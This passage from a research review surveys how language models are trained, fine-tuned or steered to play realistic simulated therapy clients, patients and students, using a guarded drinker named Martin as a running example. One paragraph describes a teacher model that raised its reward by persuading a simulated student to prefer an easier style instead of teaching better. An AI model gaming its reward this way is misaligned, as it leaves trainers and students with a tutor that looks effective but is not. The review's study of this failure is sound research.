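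Xiao and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach in their simulator, Pandora. It keeps the client's case material available, except for events that have not happened yet, and controls how the client interprets it. The software first tracks the client's feelings, trust and ability to reflect clearly. It then selects how the client would explain the experience at that moment, from blaming the immediate circumstances to linking it with a deeper belief. Finally, it plans the wording, including how much the client hedges, how openly they name emotions and how long they talk. In their example, a client who habitually belittles her achievements says only that praise makes her uncomfortable.

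That is close to what Martin needs. Early on, he could say only that the house is too quiet, even though the model has the whole story.

Four evaluators judged whether single utterances from 45 cases sounded like AI. They flagged 7.2% of Pandora's utterances, 54.4% of MindVoyager's and 67.2% of Patient-Ψ's. Without the step that plans the wording, Pandora's figure rose to 35.6%. Although Pandora doesn't hide the client's beliefs, it also matched the timing of disclosures in the original dialogues better than MindVoyager did (0.85 versus 0.67).

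These results are less impressive than they look. The evaluators were co-authors, and the researchers can't rule out that they looked up which system produced an utterance. Pandora also learns each client's habits of speech from that client's own words, which gives it an advantage in sounding like a person. Single utterances also can't show whether a client who blames the quiet house would still blame it after twenty exchanges.

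Pandora and the profiles by Mohammadi and colleagues do suggest that a model can have a belief in its input without voicing it. Those profiles also left every fact in the prompt, but the patients, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, rarely overshared or showed too much insight. The best evidence for withholding facts comes from models that are now old. MindVoyager and the Adaptive Virtual Patient used GPT-4o-mini, and PatientAct used GPT-4o. None of these trials compares how a current model plays an unaware client when the client's belief is in its prompt and when it is withheld.

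## Experiments that change the model: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and steering

Gates and state trackers control what a model reads, but they don't change the model, which developers trained to be a helpful assistant. If that training makes simulated clients too open, more training might undo that effect. Some researchers change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by fine-tuning it on conversations or by rewarding it for staying in character. Others use steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the model's activations in a chosen direction while it writes. Both approaches can work better than a prompt, but only one of the six groups described here measured resistance, and none measured unawareness.

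### Learning from people with depression

In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to play people with depression. They wanted conversations produced by people rather than models, so they collected threads from two Reddit forums about depression, transcripts of counselling videos on YouTube, crowdsourced emotional support chats, and the AnnoMI demonstrations that Yang and colleagues also used. After filtering for signs of depression and rebalancing by severity, they kept 3,042 of 5,618 conversations.

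GPT-4o wrote a profile of the distressed person in each conversation, covering their situation, symptoms, distorted thinking and resistance to support. Six experts checked a sample and accepted 85% of the traits, though more than half of those were reasonable inferences that the conversation didn't directly state. The researchers put the profile in the prompt and trained Eeyore to predict what the person had written. Eeyore therefore learned how depressed people talk from text written by people, although it started from a model that had already been post-trained.

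The data suit Martin less well. People who post in a depression forum usually know that something is wrong, and the training prompt describes the client as a "help-seeker struggling with negative emotions". But Martin came because his wife booked the appointment. GPT-4o rated resistance as high in only 249 of the conversations (8%) and as low in 1,945. The profile once had a separate entry for unwillingness to express feelings, similar to what Kim and colleagues call low openness, but the researchers dropped it after experts called it redundant.

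### Choosing the better of two replies

Eeyore then went through two rounds of preference optimisation. In this kind of training, the model receives pairs of replies to the same input, with one marked as better, and learns to make the better one more likely. Eeyore's version, direct preference optimisation, minimises this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new P(better) / old P(better)) − log(new P(worse) / old P(worse))])

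"Old" and "new" refer to the model before and during the round, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. Suppose Martin's better reply is "a few, like anybody" and his worse one explains his grief. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

The first round used 1,933 pairs of replies, all written by the model itself. In each pair, one reply was based on the correct profile and the other on a profile in which the researchers had altered 30% of the entries, for example by changing a symptom from severe to mild. The reply based on the correct profile counted as better if a GPT-4o checker agreed. Resistance is one of the profile entries, so some pairs may have taught the model to tell a guarded reply from an open one.

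In the second round, ten mental health professionals chatted with the model. At each step it offered two replies, and they chose the one more like what a real depressed person with that profile would say. They made 317 judgements, of which the researchers kept 250.

Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students then compared Eeyore with two simulated clients that ran on GPT-4o. One used the Patient-Ψ method, and the other used Roleplay-doh, which checks each reply against principles for realistic role-play. All three had the same profiles. The experts talked to each client for at least eight minutes and rated Eeyore highest on all five measures, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Its lead was largest for avoiding AI-like replies and for subtle emotion. When a model interviewed and scored the same clients, their scores did not differ significantly.

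In printed excerpts from three separate conversations, each client plays the same stressed college student. When the user tells the GPT-4o client with the Patient-Ψ profile that she needs some support, she agrees, says she finds it hard to reach out, and asks how she can start opening up more. Eeyore's replies are plainer, but it also says it is dealing with stress and anxiety as soon as the user asks what it needs help with. The profile called for low resistance, so neither reply is a mistake. A high-resistance client would have been a better test for this report. The experts also didn't rate resistance separately or score the conversation turn by turn.

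The researchers also did not test the training stages separately, so it is unclear how much the 250 expert choices contributed. Eeyore tended to end its replies too early, so the researchers adjusted it to keep going. Anyone adapting it to play a guarded client like Martin might want to undo that adjustment, because his best answer is sometimes as short as "a few".

### Training a client to resist

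*Beyond Compliance*, by a separate group (Liu and colleagues), trained a model called ResistClient directly on resistance. ResistClient was better than GPT-5.1 at resisting at the same moments as the client in a reference conversation.

The dataset was built from real counselling sessions, in which clients rarely push back. DeepSeek-V3.2 searched each session for counsellor remarks that might provoke that client, then rewrote the client's next reply and, where necessary, up to three of the turns after it. Counsellors checked the labels describing each reaction. The finished dataset has 1,849 sessions, of which 1,761 contain resistance.

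After fine-tuning on these sessions, ResistClient was trained to generate reasoning before each reply. The reasoning covers the client's profile, then how the client feels at that moment, then which reaction to choose. Experts scored each step on sample outputs. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, rewarded sound steps and replies that matched the chosen reaction.

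The design has a drawback for simulating a client like Martin. Each session contains at most one main episode of resistance, and the rest is the original, mostly cooperative conversation. A model trained on such sessions could learn to resist only briefly, after the counsellor says something wrong, whereas Martin should be guarded even before that happens.

The reasoning could also make it harder to keep a client unaware. If ResistClient writes a private note that Martin drinks to avoid grieving and doesn't realise it, that connection is in the model's input just before it generates his reply. The training rewards a convincing account of the client's motives, but a client can have convincing motives for denying something he fully understands.

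### Rewarding a client for staying in character

ResistClient's rewards apply to individual replies. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to stop characters from changing over longer conversations. They say that simulated patients with depression tend to be "cured" after a few turns.

They used three measures of consistency, all of which depend on a model judge, Llama 3.1 70B:

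1. **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of the character's lines that fit the persona prompt.
2. **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines, after the first, that don't contradict anything the character said earlier.
3. **Q&A consistency** is the share of correct answers when the researchers stop at each turn and ask the character multiple-choice questions based on the persona.

If J is 1 when the judge finds two texts consistent and 0 when it doesn't, a character with T lines has:

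prompt-to-line consistency = (1/T) × Σ J(persona, line)

The first four of Martin's five replies at the start of this report fit a man who denies having a problem. The fifth, where he explains his grief, does not. He would still score 0.8, even though that one reply ruins the exercise. His line-to-line score could be perfect, because the explanation doesn't contradict the four or five beers or the quiet house. In the experiments, too, line-to-line scores were mostly high even where the characters strayed from their personas.

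The patient task used 100 personas written by GPT-4o-mini. Their manners included guarded, avoidant and rationalising, but the researchers did not report separate results for these groups. The conversations ran to 10, 20, 40 or 60 lines (5 to 30 exchanges), making this one of the longest tests of a simulated patient. The software restated the model's role at every step and regenerated replies that did not match its assigned identity. Even so, only 66% of the lines by Llama 3.1 8B fitted the persona.

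The researchers then trained that model with reinforcement learning, rewarding each line that the judge found consistent with the persona. These rewards provide more information for training than the average does, because Martin's first four replies would earn a reward and his fifth would not.

The paper's abstract reports that inconsistency fell by over 55%. The detailed results for patients use a different measure, prompt-to-line consistency, which rose by 37.6%. If the untrained model started at the 66% it had scored earlier, its consistency would rise to about 90%, and the share of inconsistent lines would fall from 34% to roughly 10%. Reinforcement learning also beat ordinary fine-tuning, and consistency stayed high as the conversations grew longer. These results are direct evidence that training can reduce departures from a persona, at least in a small model and as scored by this judge.

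The judge's standards are somewhat doubtful, and its mistakes directly affect the reward. In the patient task, it agreed with people on 88% of its prompt-to-line decisions, and agreed with them better than they agreed with one another. But in one printed conversation with a simulated student, its explanations describe all five of the student's lines as suiting his way of learning, while its final answers mark three of them as contradictions, giving him a score of 0.4.

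### When a client ought to change

A reward for consistency may also penalise the right behaviour. Suppose an excellent counsellor gets Martin to say, late in the session, that five beers might be more than he thought. The judge receives only that line and the persona, without the counsellor's words. Because Martin is starting to admit a drinking problem that the persona has him deny, the judge could well mark the line as inconsistent.

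Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of mind. This may not matter for a client who should stay in precontemplation for the whole session. But a client who never changes can't show a trainee which of her responses worked. Bodonhelyi and colleagues had to make early simulated patients who were this rigid more flexible.

Adding "he may soften if she earns it" to Martin's persona wouldn't be enough, because the judge can't tell whether she has earned it without the conversation. The judge would also have to compare each reply with how Martin should be behaving at that point, which a state tracker could specify. The reward would then fall both when he opened up too soon and when he failed to respond to good counselling.

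A client that gives in too easily can also spoil the training of the AI that talks to it. An AI therapist trained on a compliant Martin, for example, could learn that almost anything cures him. Abdulhai and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model trained as a teacher could raise its reward without teaching better, because it could easily talk the simulated student into preferring a style of learning that was easier to teach. This concern is becoming practical, as *StudentSim* (2026) describes a tutor whose training reward depends partly on how many problems a simulated student solves after the conversation.

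### Copying a student's mistakes

Unawareness involves believing something false, as students often do. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce real students' replies, including their mistakes. The researchers used about 1,900 online conversations between human tutors and middle school students working on maths problems. At each point, the model received the real conversation so far and wrote the student's next message, which the researchers compared with the student's actual message.

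The study fine-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, then applied a round of preference optimisation. It also prompted GPT-4.1 in several ways and gave GPT-5 mini a description of the scoring criteria. As an upper limit for prompting, one version of GPT-4.1 received a summary of how the student behaved in the very conversation it was simulating.

| Simulated student | Same kind of reply as the real student | Same mistake, when the student made one |
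|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 67% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with preference optimisation | 68% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini, with the scoring criteria | 58% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1, with a summary of the conversation | 51% | 19% |

Training clearly improved the style of the replies. When a tutor asked a student whether they were happy to enter an answer, the student wrote "yes". The fine-tuned model wrote "yes thank you", while GPT-5 mini wrote a punctuated sentence stating the answer it would enter. Real students averaged about four words per message, and GPT-4.1 with an example conversation averaged eleven. The trained 8B model wrote too little, averaging just over two.

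But training barely helped models reproduce students' mistakes. A fine-tuned model reproduced the student's actual error less than a tenth of the time. Preference optimisation lowered that rate slightly, perhaps because so few of the candidate replies reproduced the error correctly. Even GPT-4.1 with the summary usually failed to reproduce it.

This test is harder than playing Martin would be. The model had to guess which of many possible mistakes a particular child had made in an equation, whereas Martin's designer can tell the model exactly what Martin misunderstands. Still, the result shows that a trained model can sound like a person without reasoning like one. A Martin fine-tuned on drinkers' conversations might give suitably short answers and still make the connection with his father that he is supposed to miss.

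The experiment also could not measure drift. Every reply followed a transcript of real student messages, so a model's bad reply never became part of its own input. All the models, especially the prompted ones, did worst early in the conversation, when they had few real messages to imitate. This fits the evidence that good examples in the transcript help a model stay in character, but a model playing Martin has to produce those examples itself. Scarlatos and colleagues describe even the best results as poor and want future work to measure realism across whole dialogues.

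### Steering a model towards impairment

Steering changes how a model behaves by altering its activations, without retraining it. A steering vector pushes the activations in a particular direction, while activation capping limits how far they can move in that direction. In *Beyond Prompt*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors to build StsPatient, which simulates patients with impaired memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning or social understanding.

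They made a separate vector for each impairment:

1. **Pairs.** GPT-5 wrote about 1,000 pairs of examples. In some, the instructions differed, with one telling the model to act as a patient with memory loss and the other as a healthy person. In others, an impaired patient and a healthy one answered the same question. Asked about breakfast, the healthy patient remembers oatmeal at eight, and the impaired one wonders whether the toast was yesterday.
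2. **Subtraction.** The researchers recorded the activations of Qwen3-8B as it processed each example, subtracted the healthy activations from the impaired ones, and averaged the differences. They scaled the result to length 1 to get the vector v.
3. **Strength.** They searched for the smallest multiplier, α, that made the impairment noticeable without making the text incoherent.
4. **Severity.** As the model writes each token, the software decides at random whether to add the vector.

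If h is the model's activations at the chosen layer, then:

new h = h + z × α × v

Here z is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. When s is 0.3, about 12 tokens in a 40-token reply receive the push. A higher s makes the patient more severely impaired.

Earlier methods usually varied the vector's strength instead, but small changes in strength can have unpredictable effects. The random method gave finer control. When people ranked conversations from mild to severe, StsPatient scored an average of 0.92 out of 1 for matching the intended order. Adding the vector to every token produced equally authentic patients but gave poor control over severity.

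In the main test, GPT-5 played a therapist who had ten turns to ask about daily life, two for each type of impairment. In a second test, human therapists held conversations of five to ten turns. Human evaluators then tried to identify the patient's impairment and rated authenticity out of 5.

| Simulated patient | Impairment identified: model / human therapist | Authenticity: model / human therapist |
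|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, steered (StsPatient) | 84% / 82% | 3.96 / 3.94 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain prompt | 56% / 56% | 3.18 / 2.90 |
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 68% / 60% | 3.32 / 3.23 |
| GPT-5, Patient-Ψ method | 60% / 58% | 3.83 / 3.91 |
| GPT-5, Roleplay-doh method | 68% / 70% | 3.78 / 3.76 |

Steering made a small model's impairments easier to recognise than those of a much stronger prompted model. It scored much higher on authenticity than a plain prompt, but only slightly higher than the better prompting methods. The evaluators were five graduate students who had also played the therapists, though none rated their own conversations. The comparison didn't include a fine-tuned model.

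Steering is an appealing way to limit drift because the software can add a vector just as often in the fiftieth reply as in the first, whereas reminders wear off. However, Zhang and colleagues scored whole conversations, so their scores don't show whether the impairment held steady. A long transcript of fluent replies might also counteract the vector's effect.

### Impairment and unawareness

The roles of a patient with a poor memory and a man who can't see his drinking problem are alike mainly in that both require the model to avoid using something it could easily use.

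Memory loss affects whatever the patient talks about, and it shows in hesitating, muddling dates and losing track of the conversation. Martin can plan a delivery round, remember what his wife said on Tuesday and argue a point. He reasons badly only about what his drinking means. Adding the vector for impaired reasoning would probably make him sound confused about everything, not just his drinking.

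An impaired person may also be painfully aware of the impairment. One of the profiles Zhang and colleagues generated for the Patient-Ψ comparison describes Maya, a designer who forgets client meetings. She has more insight into her problem than Martin will have for months. She sets several alarms, checks constantly with her spouse, and fears people will realise she is incompetent.

The evaluation form even favors patients with such insight. Two of its items are whether the patient gives specific examples that clearly illustrate their difficulties and whether the conversation provides enough detail for a clear clinical impression. A realistic patient who thought nothing was wrong could score badly on both.

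*DemMA* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer because it simulates dementia, and some patients with dementia do not recognise their own decline. It covers nine types and stages of dementia. Several model agents wrote 2,709 conversations of three to eight turns, and four experts validated the dataset. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to produce a short plan of what the patient can remember at that moment and how they feel, along with the patient's words and labels for actions such as sighing or looking away.

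Including the plan in training seems to have mattered. Experts rated the consistency of the patient's personality at 2.5 out of 5 both with a detailed clinical prompt and after training on the patient's words alone. The rating rose to 4.0 when training also included the plans and action labels. The average rating for the simulation's realism rose from 2.2 with the prompt to 3.7.

Song and colleagues state that simulated patients drift towards behaving like a fluent, polite assistant in long conversations, but they don't measure this drift. Conversations of at most eight turns are also poor preparation for it. None of their seven rating scales covers whether the patient knows anything is wrong.

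A designer could try to make a steering vector for unawareness itself. Each pair of replies would need the same facts and the same question, and differ only in how well the client understands himself. Asked about his evenings, Martin would say in one reply that the house is too quiet, and in the other that he drinks because he misses his father. The vector might capture curtness, cheerfulness or hostility instead, so it would help to test it on a client who talks openly. If he kept chatting but stopped explaining himself, the vector would be affecting his insight and not just making him talk less.

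### The price of changing the model

Suitable training data are hard to get. Real conversations with resistant clients are private, and clients who resist treatment may be the least willing to share a transcript. Eeyore relied on public sources, where most people are seeking help. ResistClient used real sessions but had a model write the resistance. DemMA and StsPatient used only synthetic examples, which protects patients but limits the simulator to how another model portrays them. If a chat model writes unaware drinkers who are a little too articulate, a simulated client trained on those examples will probably be too articulate as well.

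Changing a model also requires access to its internals. A counselling school can prompt a commercial model through an ordinary account, but it can't add a vector to the model's activations because the account gives no access to them. All six groups worked with open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. These are cheap to run, and a school could keep its students' conversations on its own computers, an advantage that Zhang and colleagues emphasise. The StsPatient experiments needed one data-centre GPU, and the DemMA experiments needed eight.

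A small model may still struggle to give Martin a stable history, a believable working life and sensible answers to whatever students ask him. Zhou and colleagues found that specialised user simulators, including UserLM-8b, had trouble following complex role-playing instructions. The comparisons here rarely test these abilities because they mostly measure how the character sounds and whether it shows the right symptoms.

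Training can also narrow the range of people a model simulates. Scarlatos and colleagues found that their trained student models tended to answer alike, although real students ranged from terse to chatty to helpless. Eeyore accepts different profiles, but only of people with depression. StsPatient needs a new vector for each impairment, and combining vectors can have unpredictable effects, which can make it harder to simulate a client who is both guarded and unaware. Its vector for impaired social understanding also produced abusive language when applied strongly, so the researchers recommend a filter and human supervision.

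A prompt is much easier to change than a trained model. If a tutor decides that Martin should be 30 and drink wine, she can edit a sentence and try him again in a minute. When a better commercial model appears, she can move the prompt to it the same day. A school with a trained model has to repeat the training on a new open model or stay with the old one. The published comparisons mostly used prompted versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. None of these trained or steered models has been compared with anything as strong as Mohammadi and colleagues' profile-based patients, which ran on the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.
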